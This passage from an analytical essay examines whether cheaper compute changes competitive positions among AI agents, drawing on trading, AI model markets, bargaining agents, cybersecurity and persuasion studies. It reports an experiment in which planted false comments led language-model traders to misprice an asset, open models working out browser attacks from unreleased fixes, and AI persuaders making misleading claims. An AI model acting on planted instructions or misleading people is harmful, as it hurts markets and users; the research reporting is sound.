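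If A instead trains against fifty different traders and their past versions, learning any one opponent's habits helps little. The abilities that help against all of them are the ones A needs anyway, such as valuing a bond quickly. The Core War runs and the 29 families of games both suggest this, and the spinning-top experiments suggest why a few opponents may not be enough. Variety alone won't help if A and its opponents can influence how their results are scored. In a simulated exchange with a flaw in its prices, all fifty traders might learn to exploit the flaw, as the seekers learned to ride boxes, and what A learned would be useless on the real exchange.

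With cheaper compute, an owner can afford to train A against fifty traders instead of one, or to search longer for B's habits. A's profits against B will rise either way, so they don't show whether A has become a better trader or has only learned to exploit B. To find out, the owner has to test A on bonds it has never traded, against traders it has never faced.

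## Markets in which every competitor speeds up

Trading firms, like the owners of agents A and B, have become faster at the same time as their rivals. They have spent years buying quicker connections and computers, and the exchanges have recorded every order. Those records, and similar ones from the market for AI models, can be used to test whether relative bounds stay fixed in real markets.

### A race for milliseconds

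In 2010 Spread Networks finished laying a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions reports that firms paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, quote an industry observer as saying that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead". By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, making the cable obsolete.

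The firms wanted speed because a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost in step over a minute but barely track each other over a thousandth of a second, because a change in one city takes time to reach the other. If the future's price jumps, a fast enough trader can buy the fund at its old price and sell the future at its new one.

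Budish and colleagues searched the exchanges' records from 2005 to 2011 for such opportunities. They found about 900 on an average day, worth roughly $75 million a year in total. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis. How far prices moved each day explained 88% of the variation in the daily number of opportunities.

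The analysis excluded opportunities worth less than 0.05 points, so the median profit could not have fallen below that figure. The cut-off matters less than it might, because the distribution of profits above it also stayed much the same outside the crisis.

### Why speed doesn't use up the prize

Suppose A offers to sell shares in a fund at $112.00, and a price jump in Chicago makes them worth $112.10. A sends the New York exchange a message to withdraw the offer, while ten other traders who saw the same jump send messages to buy at $112.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all eleven traders are equally fast, A's message has a one in eleven chance of arriving first. Otherwise, another trader makes ten cents a share at A's expense, which traders call sniping.

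If all eleven double their speed, A still escapes one time in eleven, and the loss is still ten cents. The size of the prize depends on how far prices jump, and faster messages don't change that. Winning one prize doesn't make the next one smaller either.

A has to recover these losses, so it asks a little more when it sells and pays a little less when it buys. In Budish and colleagues' model, ordinary investors ultimately pay for everything the firms spend on speed through these worse prices. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if none of them invested in speed, but any one of them would then gain by investing.

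The proposed remedy is for the exchange to collect orders for a short interval, such as a second, and then execute them all at a single price. A trader one millisecond faster than the rest would benefit only from news that came in the last millisecond before the deadline, so the advantage would be worth a thousandth as much. If the news came earlier, A could withdraw its offer before the auction. If any old offer remained, the snipers would all reach it in time and have to outbid one another, pushing the price up to $112.10.

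The speed of light limits how fast trading firms can send messages. A message needs about 4 milliseconds to get from Chicago to New York, so a round trip of 8.5 milliseconds is already close to the minimum of 8. Hex players eventually draw level because they can't improve on perfect play, but on an exchange one message always arrives first, however small the gap, so firms keep competing over smaller and smaller differences. Some pay to keep their servers in the same building as the exchange's, and Romero reports that exchanges measure the cables to make sure no firm's is even a few feet shorter than another's.

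Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how small those differences have become. Their data include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market records omit, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was only about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but races made up about a fifth of all trading.

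Races between high-frequency traders cost everyone else in the market roughly half a basis point, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The losers were therefore mostly the same firms as the winners, as one would expect if a few well-matched rivals all sped up and none pulled ahead. The combined figure does not show whether the six changed rank among themselves. It also gives little information about firms that gave up or never entered, which may have fared very differently.

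### Markets where competition shrinks the prize

Snipers all see the same news and compete to act on it first. Much of finance instead rewards working out something that other traders haven't, and there competition does reduce the profit that is left.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting the information it produces. Enough mispricing has to remain to repay the people who look for it.

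Cheaper analysis makes it profitable for traders to correct smaller pricing errors. Suppose that valuing a bond properly costs $100, and that a trader who has done so can buy 1,000 of the bonds before the price adjusts. The analysis is profitable only if the bond is mispriced by more than $0.10, so traders leave smaller errors alone. If the cost falls to $50, they will correct errors down to $0.05. Anyone who buys bonds for a pension gets a fairer price, but the last trader to take up the research still only covers its cost.

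This gives premise 5 some support that doesn't depend on B taking A's options. In the search example, the aspiration level was 0.80 when the best option was worth 1. Suppose halving the cost of a look leads competitors to correct prices until every remaining option is worth half as much. A should then accept anything worth at least 0.40. The best option is now worth 0.50, so the aspiration level is still 80% of the best, and A stops searching as early as before.

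### How long a trading signal lasts

A trading signal is a pattern that predicts returns, such as a tendency for shares that have risen lately to keep rising. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how quickly such patterns lose their value as more institutions use AI to find them. The time a signal takes to lose half its excess return is

*h* = ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*), where *δ* = *Nφρa*/*λ*.

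Here *θ* is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI traders, and *δ* is the extra fading they cause. *N* is the number of institutions, *φ* is the share of them that use AI, *ρ* is how similar their predictions are, *a* is how aggressively they trade, and *λ* is how far an order moves the price.

Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. They put the present half-life at 18 months, with 70% of institutions using AI. The 18 months is an input, taken from how fast recent signals have faded, and they work backwards from it to *δ*. It is therefore no evidence that the model is right. Keeping the other quantities fixed, the formula gives these half-lives:

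| Share of institutions using AI | Half-life of a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 months |
| 35% | 27 months |
| 70% | 18 months |
| 100% | 14 months |

The paper describes each new adopter as shortening the life of signals at an increasing rate, but its formula implies a diminishing effect. The first 35% of institutions to adopt shorten the half-life by about 30 months, and the next 35% shorten it by about nine.

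The formula's treatment of similarity is also doubtful. In the formula, AI trading does not shorten a signal's life at all if the traders' predictions have nothing in common (*ρ* = 0). But in the model all the traders observe the real pattern with some error, so even if their errors were unrelated, they would tend to buy the same underpriced shares and push the price up.

In the model, new mispricings also renew the signals. These arise when index funds have to trade because an index has changed, and when investors sell losing shares at the end of the tax year. Renewal keeps up with AI trading until adoption passes a threshold, which differs from signal to signal. At twice the threshold, a signal has half its original strength. Traders then move to the remaining signals, which weaken sooner as a result.

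Retraining adds to the problem because AI systems learn from prices that their own trades have already corrected. At the rates Meng and Chen use, a pattern would appear in those prices at about 31% of its natural strength.

In what the paper calls a Red Queen equilibrium, institutions adopt AI until its cost cancels the gain, then keep upgrading because any that stopped would fall behind. The paper concludes that the net return on this investment is zero. But the paper's equilibrium condition requires a zero return only for the institution that is just willing to adopt. Costs differ between institutions in the model, so one with cheap data and compute could still make money.

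The evidence comes from simulations matched to real filings and fund returns. The similarity of institutions' simulated portfolios, for example, rises by 42% between 2013 and 2024. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they have not shown that AI causes signals to fade. They also assume that the traders compete, although trading algorithms can learn to compete less aggressively. Their model makes the Red Queen argument precise for this kind of market but does little to confirm it.

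### Traders that make the same mistake

A market can work better for outsiders even if no trader gains an advantage over the others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where language models traded a single asset.

The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The language models received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a rough estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders.

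Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best general benchmark scores of the three models, but it produced less accurate prices than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weakest. When every trader used Claude, the price was off by 2.10 on average, compared with 1.33 when every trader used Gemini. Gemini placed larger orders when price and value differed, which closed the gap faster.

Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments a round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The models sold when they should have bought, and each additional model increased the error. The comments also told them to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions, and a real rumour might have less effect.

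Errors cancel out across many traders only if the traders make different ones. If each trader's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the average error of *N* traders has variance

*σ*²[(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*].

Adding traders averages out the variation specific to each one but not the variation they share. Ross and colleagues measured this by giving seven models 64 trading situations and removing the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models also behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same developer, but this trend is tentative because it rests on 21 pairs drawn from seven models.

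If two rival AI trading agents both upgrade to better models, their relative capacities may not change. Pension funds that trade on the same exchange may still get more accurate prices on most days, and far less accurate ones on a day when both agents act on the same false report.

### AI models as products

AI developers compete for customers much as traders compete for mispriced bonds. A released version of a model is useful for testing the Red Queen argument because its weights, and therefore its absolute capability, stay fixed while its rivals improve.

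Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on the marketplace OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They called a version frontier if it was among the most capable tenth on sale when it launched. Measured from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to try it, the median frontier version had lost half its share of revenue after twelve weeks, three quarters after twenty weeks and 96% after a year.

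Newer versions from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the loss. The developer's own newer versions accounted for a tenth to a third, depending on how closely they substitute for the old one, and price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none. The decline also happened within individual applications, as their makers replaced one model with another.

The loss is hard to tie to particular releases. An incumbent lost about 23% of its share in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but it also lost about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release. Comparable rivals appear more than once a fortnight and customers take weeks to switch, so the effects of successive releases overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the part of the loss due to rivals from who gained share each week. Their method assumes that versions at least 26 weeks old, with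 unchanged prices, keep the same appeal to buyers. Raising that age to a year reduces the part attributed to rivals to just over half, though few versions that old were on sale early in the period.

### The formula for falling behind

Zhang and colleagues derive the rate of loss from a model of how buyers choose. If prices are equal, version *i* has the market share

*s*ᵢ = e^(*θk*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*θk*ₘ),

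where *k* is a version's capability score, the sum runs over everything on sale, and *θ* (unrelated to the *θ* for trading signals) is how strongly buyers respond to capability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with many players, and e^(*θk*) is a version's strength. If every version gained *g* a year, the factor e^(*θg*) would cancel and no share would change, as in Hex. If version *i* stands still while the others gain *g* a year, its share falls at the rate

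*θ*(1 − *s*ᵢ)*g*.

With capability measured in standard deviations across models, the estimate of *θ* is 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by *g* = 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version held 1.6% of the market. The formula then gives a rate of 2.78, which means a version loses 94% of its share in a year. The week-by-week accounting, which uses neither *θ* nor *g*, gives about 92%.

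A developer with 27% of the market would lose 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models, according to the same formula. If all developers of closed models stopped together, each would still lose about 41% of its share, because openly available models would keep improving.

Developers can hold their place by continuing to release new models. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although its individual versions lost share, as other developers' versions did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic's frontier releases came a median of one week after a rival's.

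Buyers gained from absolute progress throughout. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a version already on sale, so buyers got the benefit by moving to newer versions.

### Why share is not revenue

A model version that loses most of its market share may still earn as much as before if the market grows enough. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept only a twelfth of its share would have earned the same amount. The median frontier version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than it had soon after launch.

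But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers' total revenue. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue. Customers on OpenRouter can also switch models by changing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

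### Programming and translation

The speed of decline depends on what customers use a model for. For each of twelve uses, Zhang and colleagues compared the formula with the actual fall in a frontier version's share of tokens. The formula matched the actual fall well on average, but not for every use.

| Use | Response to capability (*θ*) | Half-life from the formula | Measured half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
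| Programming | 3.03 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Finance | 2.20 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Science | 1.73 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 2.23 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Marketing | 1.67 | 27 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 1.83 | 22 weeks | No decay |

Programmers respond most strongly to capability, perhaps because a coding agent fails when its model does. Also, the biggest users are coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week, so even a small improvement quickly makes up for the work of testing and adapting to a new model.

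Versions used for marketing lost half their share in 22 weeks, while those used for translation showed no decay. The estimates don't support the explanation that existing models already translate well enough, because translation customers responded to capability about as strongly as marketing customers.

Zhang and colleagues point instead to slow adoption. On average, a frontier version's share of translation traffic rose from 1.6% soon after launch to 3.0% about a year later, because new customers were still arriving while others left. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens. Measured from each version's peak, translation share did decay, at about a third of the predicted rate.

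### Fixed positions and changing prizes

A general fall in the price of compute should leave A and B in the same relative position, provided both can buy it on the same terms and each sale goes to whichever is better at that moment. Customers have to compare the two often, because otherwise A can keep its place for months without improving, and B gains little from its extra compute in the meantime. The rules also have to reward small leads. An exchange that held an auction every second, for example, would remove most of the advantage of B's speed without slowing B down.

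An agent's income can change even when its share of the market stays the same. Suppose the contested trades are worth $3,000 a day and A, with half as much capacity as B, wins a third of them. If the trades are like sniping, A still earns $1,000 a day after the price of compute halves for both. If they are like research, competition may halve the mispricing, and A's third brings in $500. If the market instead grows twelvefold, as OpenRouter did, A's third could be worth $12,000.

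In these markets, the ratio of competitors' capacities predicts fairly well who wins, as premise 4 requires. But the value of winning also depends on the exchange's rules, the cost of research and the growth of demand.

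## Rivals with unequal compute or unequal tasks

Premise 3 of the Red Queen argument is that an agent's rivals gain capacity at the same rate as the agent. A price cut alone would have that effect, because it increases what everyone's dollar buys by the same factor. But owners also decide how much to spend. Suppose a dollar buys *p* times as much compute as it did a year ago, A's owner spends *s* times as much, and B's owner spends *r* times as much. A's compute grows by a factor of *ps* and B's by *pr*, so the ratio of A's compute to B's changes by a factor of *s*/*r*, whatever the value of *p*.

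### Budgets at the frontier

OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year over that period, which would mean cheaper chips account for a factor of 2.2 and higher spending for a factor of nearly 8. The split is rough, because the 49% comes from purchase prices and OpenAI rents most of its chips. By this estimate, a rival that started with the same compute as OpenAI and kept its budget fixed would have more than doubled its compute but ended up with about an eighth of OpenAI's.

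The other leading developers have kept much closer than that. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its rivals had to raise their budgets at a similar rate to keep their positions relative to it.

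Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, a share that has been falling. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

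A developer doesn't need to own chips to compete, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. But a developer does need money. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that one of the six, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although its revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

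### How far the followers trail

Most of the leading low-budget developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best of these have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model released in April, about eight months behind.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The private figure probably better predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks.

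A gap of a few months between rivals can make a large difference on hard tasks. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about twelve times as high, so it would succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

The gap between Chinese and American models shows no steady trend. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, but the lag has ranged from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes cycles in which a leader jumps ahead and the followers then narrow the gap.

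If the lag stays the same while everyone's compute grows at a steady rate, the ratio of capacities also stays the same. Suppose every developer's compute grows fourfold a year and compute alone determines capability. A developer seven months behind then has the compute the leader had seven months ago, which is 45% of what the leader has now, and it will still have 45% next year. Premise 3 therefore predicts a lag that fluctuates without growing, even though the followers never catch up.

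Followers trail leaders by less time than the gap in their compute spending implies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 20 months. If better algorithms, shared by everyone, also tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, the lag would be 11 months. Most measured lags are shorter than either.

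*Keeping up with the GPTs* looks for advantages that help poor developers more than rich ones, since an advantage that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Inventing better algorithms doesn't qualify, because testing them takes a lot of compute and rich developers can outbid poor ones for researchers. Ideas also spread from rich developers to poor ones, but they spread from poor to rich too, especially when the poor developer publishes its models.

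Training on a stronger model's output, loosely called distillation, favours the follower more clearly. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) scored 79.8% on a test of competition mathematics. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, so there is a limit to how small the copy can be. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

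Distillation also ties the follower's progress to the leader's, because better models from the leader produce better training data for the follower. This is a reason to expect similar growth rates even from developers with very different budgets. Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Growth rates would not stay equal if being ahead made a developer grow faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models this for two economies, a leader and a follower. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on logarithmic scales. Once any initial head start is over, and as long as chips are plentiful, they change at the rates

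d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*.

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the leader's two advantages fade as the follower imitates and invests. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI (*β*), and better AI gets used more widely (*ρ*). If *a* and *b* are positive, both advantages shrink to zero when *βρ* is less than *ab* and grow without limit when *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

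For example, suppose each advantage would fade by about 20% a year if left alone, so *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the leader's advantages eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the advantages eventually grow by about 10% a year.

When chips are scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run, but it can pull ahead by spending its higher income on more chips, which the follower can't afford to match. It can pull ahead faster if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the equations, *a* is then negative, and the quality gap widens even if nothing else contributes to it.

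Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up with the leader or was on course to do so. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in 96% of those, AI was speeding up its own development.

These shares are poor guides to what is likely, because they largely reflect the ranges Sytsma chose. In more than 60% of the range for *a*, AI speeds up its own development. In the rest, *ab* can't exceed 0.11, while *βρ* averages 0.25, so most draws favour the leader before the simulation starts. Sytsma presents the results as conditional rather than as a forecast. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that followers try no harder to catch up as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did try harder, the gap could become very large but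 would stop growing.

The condition itself is more useful, because people can look for evidence on each part of it. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that frontier companies' use of their own AI for research gave them a benefit that was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. By October, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling about every month. This measures spending, not faster progress, but it suggests that the April judgement may not hold for long.

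However, rapid copying makes *a* larger. Gundlach and colleagues expect diminishing returns to compute to help low-budget developers, and returns also diminish for compute used when running a model. Fogelson and colleagues note that these returns have so far diminished sharply even when measured by the length of task a model can complete, a measure with no ceiling.

### Stronger and weaker agents in the same market

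A difference between models can also affect people who never chose to compete. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of its employees, who traded their own belongings and had $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking back with anyone.

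Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and nobody learned which until after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

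In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Using all 782 deals in the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. But agents chose their own deals, so the estimates overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

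If both sides of a deal upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the estimated effects of the seller's and buyer's models nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. This is the Red Queen result for the price, which one side can improve only at the other's expense. The plain average price was $18.63 when both sides had Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so part of it probably reflects differences in what was for sale.

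The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but there could also be a real preference that the survey was too small to detect. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results.

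This matters for premise 3 because rivals keep pace only if the one falling behind notices and spends more. A trading firm sees its profits drop, but someone who sold a bicycle for $38 has no way to know that another agent would have got $65 for it.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an independent study, also found that larger models bargained better. In simulated consumer markets where models bargained with each other, those with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model affected the result much more than the buyer's did, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal.

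Better agents can also increase the combined value of a bargain to both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts and found that more capable models captured more of the total gain available and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Upgrading both sides' agents may therefore benefit both parties even if the price stays the same.

### Attackers and defenders

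Two bargaining agents do much the same job, but in software security, one side looks for flaws to exploit and the other for flaws to repair. Equal growth in capacity therefore may not affect both sides equally.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attackers often benefit at first and the defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find. The two sides search independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed. If each side finds a share *f* of the flaws, the attacker can use 100*f*(1 − *f*) of them. This number rises until *f* reaches one half, then falls.

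The defender's search effort doubles with each row of the table. Each doubling gives both sides another chance to find the flaws they missed.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker searches equally hard | Usable flaws if the attacker searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 16 |
| 18% | 15 | 27 |
| 33% | 22 | 37 |
| 55% | 25 | 36 |
| 80% | 16 | 19 |
| 96% | 4 | 4 |

The ratio of the two sides' efforts is constant down each column, but the number of usable flaws rises and then falls. Premise 4 therefore fails here, even if premise 3 holds exactly. Unequal effort also matters less as both sides search more. At the top of the table, an attacker that searches twice as hard has nearly twice as many flaws to use, but at the bottom it gains almost nothing because few flaws are left to find.

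The defender's advantage depends on some generous assumptions. Real programs keep gaining new flaws as people and AI agents add code, and an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. A fix also protects users only once they install it.

Delays in delivering security updates already cause problems. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Suppose an update reaches users ten days after the fix is published. Users are safe if attackers need 20 days to turn the fix into an attack, but if cheaper compute reduces that to two days, users are exposed for eight days, however quickly the defender found the flaw.

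The lag between closed and open models helps defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open models released by June 2026 matched closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Organisations with access to the best closed models now have about four to seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar model with its safeguards removed.

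Later results don't show the gap continuing to close. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed well below the latest frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released models that search code for vulnerabilities, and that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used an earlier GLM to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Like the rabbit in the life-dinner principle, a hospital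 has more to lose than its attacker, but this stronger incentive helps only if the hospital can act on it.

Individual cases like these can't show whether defenders are past the peak in the table, and AISI's simulated networks can't either, because they have no active defenders. For now, the delay in delivering repairs looks like a better reason for concern than any general advantage in finding flaws.

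### How long relative bounds hold

Where outcomes depend on the ratio of compute, the Red Queen argument holds for any constant inequality, but the effects of unequal growth accumulate. In most of the games that researchers have measured, two evenly matched players move to about 60–40 once one has twice the other's compute. One owner would gain that twofold lead in about 21 months if it tripled its compute budget every year, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, while the other doubled its budget, as Z.ai might if its spending followed its past revenue growth. If one grew as fast as OpenAI did from 2023 to 2025 and the other relied on falling prices alone, it would take eight months. With a difference of only 10% in yearly growth, it would take seven years.

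By that standard, premise 3 is a reasonable approximation for the largest developers over a year or two, but a poor one for a firm that expects cheaper compute to let it keep up with its rivals without a bigger budget. Smaller developers can hold their position for longer by learning from the leader's models, but they lose that help if the leader doesn't release its best ones.

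## People, rules and tests that do not improve with compute

Agent A competes with B for trades. It also sells bonds to a pension fund manager, answers to a regulator who reviews its trades, and has to calculate the interest on every bond. Premise 2 of the Red Queen argument is that much of an agent's difficulty comes from other optimizers. The fund manager and the regulator are optimizers too, since they pursue their own ends, but cheaper compute doesn't make either of them think faster.

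Suppose A and B each double their compute every year for five years, while the manager and the regulator get 10% better at their jobs each year (an illustrative figure). A's margin is its capacity divided by the capacity, or fixed difficulty, of what it faces.

| What A faces | Examples | Growth over five years | Growth in A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals that improve | Agent B | 32-fold | None |
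| Parties that improve slowly | The fund manager, the regulator | 1.6-fold | 20-fold |
| Things that don't adapt | Bond arithmetic, a fixed licensing test | None | 32-fold |

Some tasks involve all three groups at once. When A had enough compute for 1,000 looks, B's searching accounted for 2,000 of the 2,500 units of difficulty A faced, or 80%. If both agents' compute grows tenfold and everything else stays the same, B's share rises to 98%. Premise 2 therefore becomes more accurate as compute gets cheaper, because A and B outgrow everything else they face. A is in no better position against B, but the fund manager now faces an agent with ten times the capacity.

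### AI against expert persuaders

A larger margin in capacity matters to people only if it gives an agent more influence over them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this influence in nearly 19,000 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

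| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The gap, estimated separately for each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

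The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. The AI's advantage thus seems to come from volume, which cheaper compute can increase, although a reader can take in only a limited amount.

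Listeners risked being misled, because whether they suspected a persuader of making things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, so a listener could come away better or worse informed.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for it. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Giving to a children's charity does the donor little harm, but a fraudster could use the same persuasive skill.

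Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Anyone who wants to change opinions lastingly probably has to keep talking to the same people.

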